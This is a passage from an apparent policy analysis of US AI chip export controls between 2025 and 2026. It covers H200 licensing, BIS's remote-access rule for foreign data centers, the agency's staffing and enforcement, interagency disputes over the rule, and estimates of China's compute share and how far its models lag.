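- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there and confirm the chip's speed, memory and link bandwidth.
- The buyer must not be a military user or on the Entity List, and must have procedures to keep such users from renting the chips.
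- The exporter must list any intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or have parent companies there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to anyone the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The volume limit is generous. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American users, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have let India import under its national limit. The volume limit keeps American buyers ahead in any one product but does little to restrict China's total computing power.

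The laboratory test addresses the old problem that a manufacturer might sell a chip that is faster than its specifications, but it can't show what the buyer does with the chip afterwards. To monitor that use, BIS relies on the Chinese buyer's checks on its own customers and on whatever BIS can verify itself. The conditions on remote users and trained models are the most interesting part of the rule for compute governance because they regulate the use of chips after delivery, but they are also the hardest to enforce inside China.

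The easier policy covered only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. An H200 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial, as did one shipped directly from Taiwan to China. BIS did not explain the difference, but it makes sense if officials wanted every chip to pass through an American laboratory and customs post.

BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year. The H200 trade may not have lasted. Eastland reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling H200s under licence and that they should expect no revenue from China. In the three months to October, Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips.

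### Controls as a bargaining instrument

The H20 and H200 decisions are good evidence that chip access had become something to trade. Giving the government 15 or 25 percent of the revenue doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so either the H20 was still too dangerous to sell in August 2025 or there had been no security reason to restrict it in April. Lutnick's remark about magnets directly connects at least one of the decisions to trade talks.

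Officials treated another control similarly in November 2025, when BIS suspended its new restrictions on companies owned by Entity List members. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, writes that the suspension followed trade negotiations with China. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, describes export control in this period as an "executive bargaining chip".

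Trump repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and the January rule kept them under a presumption of denial. A respectable argument for selling older chips is that a closed Chinese market gives Huawei guaranteed customers and the money to improve its products. That argument would support selling the H200 even if the US government received no payment from the sales.

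Supporters of compute governance had hoped the controls would give the US government leverage for an agreement on AI. By early 2026 it had used some of that leverage, but the known terms covered magnets, tariffs and revenue. None required China to limit or report its training of AI models.

### The data-center threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned its attention to rented chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

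The central provision, the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or Country Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Group D:5 is the set of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it treats rentals less strictly than most sales to the same companies.

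Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives its size in chips, and dividing it by 16 gives its speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4.2 years

A Chinese company using the most computing power allowed without a licence would take more than four years at full speed, or over ten at 40 percent utilization, to reach the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. This licence threshold is also less than one percent of the 10^20 operations per second at which Executive Order 14110 required clusters to be reported.

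National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 334 B200s to exceed the threshold, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks with 72 chips each. The Diffusion Rule had let a buyer in most countries receive more than twice that amount each year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low" for this reason.

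The threshold is higher than it looks. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at the arithmetic involved. On 758 chips, the same run would take about five months. The threshold is a serious obstacle to training the largest models, but it would not stop a patient and efficient developer from producing something like V3.

TPP measures capacity, so renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend appears to count as much as renting them for three years, although the second customer could do about 500 times as much training. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, would have distinguished between the two. BIS's measure is easier for an exporter to apply before the sale, when nobody has used the chips yet.

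### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the control by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 400 in Jakarta would exceed the threshold if it ran the two sites as one pool.

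The wording also suggests that BIS counts all of an operator's Chinese customers together. Ten startups that each rent 100 chips at one site would then trigger the requirement, though none could train a large model with its share. A single company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 without pushing any operator over the limit. If the company itself connected the ten sites for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but the operators and their suppliers would have trouble detecting the connection.

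Exporters have to investigate their customers' customers. They must be able to show BIS what checks a data center runs on its users, including checks for ownership or control by Chinese persons. If a data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. This presumption removes much of the protection that ignorance had given sellers in the smuggling cases.

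Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also covers customers who train models for D:5 companies or provide models to them. Suppose a Singaporean startup with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a company in Hangzhou. The supplier would therefore have to ask about the startup's clients as well as its owners.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center starts renting enough of its installed chips to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this rule. Data centers that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

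Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The cloud proposal of January 2024 would have covered that provider, but BIS never finalized it, so customer checks are now stricter in Malaysia than in Virginia.

### The recommender exception

Chinese companies use many AI chips abroad to choose which videos, posts or products to show people. BIS exempted data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", if the supplier reports the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. The system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The exception does not apply if the system generates text, pictures, video or software, or contains a model that does.

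A Chinese video app could therefore use 10,000 H100s in Thailand to rank clips for its viewers, but would lose the exemption if it also trained a chatbot there. The same chips can do both, and switching between them takes a change of software. BIS would learn from the report how much hardware the app uses, but not whether it uses it only for ranking. Engineers have proposed building workload reporting into chips, which would help BIS check this, but the rule does not require it.

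How the exception works is also somewhat unclear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS's explanation of the rule contradicts the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

### Five more countries and the UAE

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips while Chinese companies could not buy them at home. Smuggling and data centers that rented to China both contributed to these imports. BIS now requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to these four countries or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. About 40 countries already had such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For the five new countries, BIS will consider how well each one enforces its own export controls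 and cooperates with American officials. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in the United States don't need a licence in the five countries, but their suppliers have to report the shipments to BIS every month. This spares the big American cloud companies a lot of delay. However, a US headquarters doesn't show that a company is honest, since Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, was a Houston company.

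Holland & Knight list separate terms for the UAE, where exporters need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list. The relief Hawkins described in July therefore does not extend to an ordinary cloud company in Dubai. Negotiated access for named organizations has replaced the Diffusion Rule's fixed allocation for the UAE as a whole.

The November rule also made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. Factories and packaging plants must presume that many advanced chips fall under 3A090, and BIS left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Designers from some friendly countries have lost options too. Israeli companies, for example, cannot become "authorized" designers and need individual approval.

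### What was left of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exception and 4E091, the classification for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This left US export controls with no threshold based on training compute. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture and test servers.

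It also abolished the Validated End-User program for data centers. Suppliers to a data center in Saudi Arabia, for example, now have to apply for ordinary licences. BIS can still attach conditions to each licence, but there is no longer a published standard that applies to every eligible country and that operators can prepare for.

### Whether renting counts as exporting

BIS had long told cloud companies that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or know-how to the user. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the outgoing Congress, would have amended the 2018 statute to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass it. The bill had some bipartisan support but did not become law, and BIS issued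 its rule without it.

BIS's position is strongest for new shipments, because section 744.24 requires a licence for the chip on the basis of its expected rental, not for the rental itself. The 2022 supercomputer control worked in much the same way. BIS also has a reasonable argument about installed chips whose use changes, because its regulations already treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer.

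The argument is much weaker for a data center that was already renting chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 and continues to do so, because nobody ships anything and the use stays the same. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such an operator would violate. The threat of "future export restrictions" may still be enough to make operators comply, since a data center that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

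BIS made a further claim about the past. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now maintains that this has always covered a data center whose main remote user is such a company, meaning one that takes more than 50 percent of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. The old control, read this way, and the new one cover different cases:

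| H100s rented to a Chinese company | Section 744.23, as BIS now reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | No licence | No licence |
| 600 of 1,000 | Licence | No licence |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | No licence | Licence |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | Licence | Licence |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", which seems fair. The phrase "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads it. But if large rentals had been illegal since 2023, BIS would have had little reason to describe training for Chinese companies as only a red flag in May 2025, or to ask Congress for new powers. Companies that built data centers in Malaysia for Chinese tenants could reasonably have believed they were obeying the law.

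A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export rules from the usual procedure for challenging regulations, so a court would most likely consider the question when a company defends itself against a penalty.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may supply some of the missing authority. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill would also let Congress stop individual licenses, a review process that The Business Times compares to the one for arms sales. According to The Korea Times, the White House added provisions on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers.

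At first, the ban would matter more than Congress's power to review licences. The President can veto a resolution disapproving an arms sale, and Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution. If chip licences followed the same procedure, a president determined to allow sales would usually succeed once the ban had expired, though only after a public argument. The provisions on remote access could matter for longer, because they might give BIS the explicit authority that the Remote Access Security Act was meant to provide.

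A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the annual defense bill. It would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips, an idea BIS partly adopted in its January conditions. The politics changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public.

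On 3 December, congressional leaders agreed to keep three chip measures in the final defense package, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Trump had not endorsed the AI Overwatch Act by late November, and the administration could still ask for changes before Congress votes. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the AI Overwatch Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

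## The Bureau of Industry and Security as the compute agency

Nearly every chip measure since October 2022 has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more to do. It now has to judge which foreign data centers rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. If the Chip Security Act passes, it will also oversee checks on where chips are. BIS took on the role of regulating computing power in general because it already had powers that other agencies lacked, although Congress never chose it for that role.

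The most useful of these is authority over goods. Under the 2018 Act, BIS can refuse to license a chip sale, and it can fine a seller up to twice the value of an illegal transaction without going to court. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, describes BIS as responsible for both civil and criminal enforcement. Its agents investigate suspected smugglers, and the Justice Department prosecutes them.

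BIS can also act fast because it may put an export rule into force before taking public comments. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, two months before the comment deadline of 19 January 2027 given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But BIS asked for comments first on its 2024 proposals about model reporting and cloud customers, and it finalized neither.

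BIS gets technical advice from committees of industry engineers and officials, who can discuss confidential material in closed meetings. It consulted one of these committees before rewriting its definition of chip performance in 2023. The engineers know the products well, but many of their employers sell the goods that BIS controls.

### How four departments decide on a licence

The State, Defense and Energy Departments can each recommend that BIS approve an application, deny it or return it. If they disagree with BIS or with each other, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The Commerce Department appoints the committee's chair, who decides the case alone after hearing from all four departments.

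A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting certain delays such as waiting for information from the applicant.

Suppose Commerce wants to let a Chinese cloud company buy H200s and the other three departments object. The chair of the Operating Committee could approve the sale, but the other departments could appeal and overturn the decision by three votes to one. Commerce therefore has the advantage in routine cases but can lose when senior officials in the other departments care about the outcome.

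The other departments don't always have the information they need. In June 2025, GAO reported that BIS handled applications in an unclassified system while the other departments used a classified one. BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate site that few reviewers outside BIS could open, and Energy officials didn't always know that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS shared more information during disputes.

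Defense officials also told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The other departments had not agreed to the changes, and some officials discovered them only when they looked up old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions in five cases, saying that the conditions repeated the exporter's own promises or didn't apply to the sale. Those reasons may have been sound, and seven is a tiny number among tens of thousands of licences.

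Licence conditions have since become more important for AI chips. The January 2026 rule uses them to control how Chinese buyers use H200s. If BIS dropped such a condition, the sale would be much harder to distinguish from an unrestricted one.

### Workload and staff

The figures GAO collected show where BIS grew before the second Trump administration:

| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
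| Annual budget | about $93 million | about $190 million | +104% |
| Positions in the licensing office | 217 | 218 | almost none |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |

The licensing office's workload rose from about 114 applications per position to 174. Its staff also write regulations and classify products, which reduced the time they had for each application.

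AI chips explain little of this growth. BIS took over licensing for many firearms in 2020 and tightened controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The chip rules added fewer than 1,700 applications in their first year. But a chip application can take far more work than a routine one, because officials may have to investigate a data center's owners and customers.

Congress didn't provide much extra money for that work at first. BIS's budget reached $163 million in 2022, including $22 million in emergency funds because of the war in Ukraine. According to GAO, the agency spent its 2022 and 2023 budget increases mainly on the Russia controls and on a new office that deals with foreign threats to communications technology. That office received 104 of the 182 positions BIS added between 2013 and 2024.

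GAO also found that BIS had made no comprehensive long-term staffing plan since 2016. BIS said it had used a staffing model in 2024 to estimate its needs, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model. Congress therefore had no good way to tell how many more staff the chip controls required.

More staff would not have prevented every delay. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, which had taken an average of 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. One official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years, and Reuters' sources blamed turmoil at the agency.

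### Money for enforcement

The second Trump administration began by withholding $20 million in emergency funds from BIS, or 10.5 percent of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators from both parties challenged the legality of the administration's wider decision to release only some of the emergency money Congress had approved.

Within three months the administration was asking for much more. It wanted $303 million for fiscal 2026, partly to hire nearly 200 enforcement agents and to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, nearly a quarter more than in 2024, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

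BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the request in July 2026, saying that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to expand their unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

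The licensing side would get far less, with 38 more positions for engineers and other technical experts. Kessler also requested $20 million for a program that investigates whether imports such as steel, medicines and cars threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. Even if BIS had a much larger budget, its leaders would have to divide their attention between AI chips and many other subjects.

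Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures partly support this claim. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and its enforcement unit had a budget of $122 million in 2026.

But a few large cases can dominate such totals. Kessler's examples included a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence over chip design software. His only example involving AI servers was a criminal indictment. Penalties are also a poor measure of success, because a control that deters smugglers produces fewer fines.

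The emphasis on enforcement may have a drawback. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry. Honest exporters need guidance on rules as complicated as the one on linked data centers, and BIS depends on companies for much of its knowledge of new chips.

### Paying informants

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The bill then went to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes its main terms:

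- An informant whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects.
- BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set up a secure website for reports.
- BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, and update the informant every 30 days.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawfully reporting violations.

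A fund that receives money from export fines would pay for the program. An informant could earn between $9.5 million and $28.5 million from a penalty the size of Cadence's.

Such rewards suit chip smuggling because insiders often know things an inspector can't easily discover. Anyone who helped move the real servers in the Supermicro case, for example, could have exposed the alleged replicas. Informants get a share only of the money the government collects, so the incentive is weaker when the smuggler is a shell company in Malaysia with no assets to seize. The deadlines would also add work for agents who, by Kessler's account, already have too many leads.

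### The agency that could test models

After Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency, which has no general power to regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, researchers from the Institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies for abilities such as assisting with biological research and cyberattacks.

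In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more of a national security focus. That September the Center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, finding that they performed worse than leading American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions.

BIS could compel American developers to answer questions under the Defense Production Act, but its engineers specialized in hardware and other traded goods. If a developer reported that its model had refused nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon, BIS would have struggled to judge whether the test questions were hard enough. The Institute had people who could judge that, but it could have run its own tests only with the developer's permission.

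Executive Order 14110 divided the work between NIST and BIS. Both reported to the Secretary of Commerce, so in principle one department could have combined BIS's legal power with NIST's technical skill. The order lasted less than 15 months, too short to establish a permanent arrangement.

### Secrecy and domestic oversight

BIS has good reasons to prepare chip controls in private. Advance notice could lead buyers to stockpile chips, a risk BIS cited in 2023. Officials may also rely on intelligence they can't publish about a Chinese laboratory. And the companies that suffer most from a mistake are often foreign buyers whom the US government is trying to hold back anyway.

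Those reasons are much weaker for American AI developers. A reporting duty still serves its purpose if developers get six months' notice, and regulators need outside researchers to tell them whether a safety test works. The public also has a stake in the result, but the companies' reports to BIS were confidential. An agency whose main task is to keep technology from adversaries may also pay too little attention to accidents in the United States.

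The practical case for using BIS was that no other agency had suitable powers in 2023. NIST could not compel developers, and the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair or deceptive business practices was poorly suited to overseeing secret training runs. Creating a new regulator would have required an act of Congress. BIS also showed that it could work more openly when it published its 2024 reporting proposal for public comment.

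That reply is a better argument for using BIS as a stopgap than for making it the permanent regulator. California's legislature debated its frontier AI law in public and required developers to publish safety information, so a government with time to legislate doesn't have to use an export agency's methods.

### Who holds the pen

By late 2026, other departments were openly disputing BIS's control of chip policy. BIS's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS did not explain the wording. Former Commerce under secretary Christopher Padilla called the agency's distancing of itself from the rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*,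 which summarizes a South China Morning Post report.

The most likely explanation is a dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. BIS began investigating it in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, according to *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026). On 13 November 2026, two days before BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. He added, "But Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

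Under the rules, Commerce can't block a listing alone. The committee that adds names decides by majority vote, and State, Defense and the Treasury hold three of the five votes when the Treasury takes part. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listings, so Commerce may be able to block a listing just as effectively by delaying it. Bessent did not say whether the committee had voted.

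Caputo and Curi (2026), citing six unnamed sources in *Scoop*, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Trump has said that Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed decision to avoid escalating tensions with China, which fits part of the sources' account.

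The press release therefore looks like an attempt by Commerce's leaders to disown a rule they had opposed. WilmerHale also read the wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. Legal caution may have contributed, given the doubts about BIS's authority over rented computing power. But the timing, ten days after the reported meeting, suggests that the political dispute mattered more.

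Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Whatever he says about who wrote the rule, it was issued in Kessler's name because the Treasury and the National Security Council can't amend the export regulations. BIS will also process the licence applications and investigate violations, so officials who reportedly resisted tighter controls will strongly influence how strictly the government applies them.

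## What the controls did to Chinese AI

In November 2026, four years after the controls began, the Treasury and Commerce Departments were arguing over chip policy. Chinese companies owned a small share of the world's AI chips, but their best models were only months behind the leading American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast, rating the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models.

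### Counting China's chips

Estimates of China's share of AI compute run from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure covered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rented abroad. ChinaTalk counted these too, along with chips from smaller Chinese designers. Its median estimates add up as follows, against a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents:

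| Source | H100-equivalents | Running share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because it comes largely from company filings. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable. It ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese customers. A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much compute China needs to train and run its models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though he says his method involved more guesswork.

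In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Customs data show where chips went but not who rents them, and smugglers falsify the destination.

China's largest known data centers are also smaller than America's. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is based partly on satellite images. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. China may have larger sites that outsiders have not found, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

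The controls caused only part of this gap. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies paid smugglers and rented chips in Malaysia, which they would have had much less reason to do if they had been free to buy all the chips they could afford.

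### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates their output of AI chips as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

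The main limit on Huawei's output in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their export in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make that year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks. Epoch forecasts that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of around a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

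Epoch calculated these figures from analysts' estimates of memory production, and its total for 2026 matches a press report of Huawei's own plans. The forecast for 2028 is much less certain. Comparing rated speeds also leaves out software, so it probably overstates Huawei's position. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. But rated speed understates how useful Huawei's chips are for generating text. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one system, which could partly make up for the weakness of each chip.

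Controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from packing transistors as densely as TSMC, and the December 2024 controls cut off foreign memory. 3A090 has little to do with these production limits because it restricts the finished chips that China can buy. The October 2022 rule included some of the equipment controls, but the evidence on Huawei is mainly about the effects of restricting chip production.

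### What developers say and what Nvidia sells

The most detailed Chinese account of the shortage comes from minutes of an investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

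Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests that he did say something similar, but it doesn't confirm the numbers. A founder asking for money also has a reason to say that his company lacks only money and chips.

Nvidia's sales in China are known much more precisely, but they depend on Beijing as well as Washington. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter that ended in July 2025, when Washington had blocked them. Large orders still didn't come after Washington allowed sales again. *輝達本季財測 未納大陸市場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, puts H20 sales in the next quarter at about $50 million.

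The H200 did better at first. Nvidia's revenue from China in the quarter to October 2026 was $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its total, and came from licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But Beijing chose to limit imports, which caused part of China's shortage in 2026. Citing Reuters, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so those chips would have given China about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

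### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that models whose weights anyone can download have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The second figure covers a shorter period and includes open models from every country, so it doesn't show that China has narrowed the gap by three months.

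The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another new Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The two results are compatible because a few months can make a large difference on these tasks.

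Test scores can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. But when the best models all score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores may hide a larger difference on harder tasks.

Measuring the lag in months is difficult because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have equal scores, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model released in August scores between American models from January and June. The lag is seven months if measured from the weaker American model, but only two if measured from the stronger. Fitting a smooth trend to each country's models reduces this error.

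### Why the two gaps differ

A large shortage of compute produces a surprisingly small delay. The leading developers' training compute has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight. A developer that waits a month before matching the leader's current model therefore needs less compute relative to the leader, by 1/6 + 1/8 = 7/24 of a halving. One full halving takes 24/7, or about 3.4, months:

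lag in months ≈ 3.4 × log2(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

With a twentieth of the leader's compute, a developer would be about 15 months behind, which is in the middle of the range given in the DeepSeek minutes. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to having between half and a quarter of the leader's compute. This is a rough calculation from past averages, and it assumes that the follower learns of new methods as soon as the leader does. But it shows why a twentyfold gap in chips should not make models look twenty times worse.

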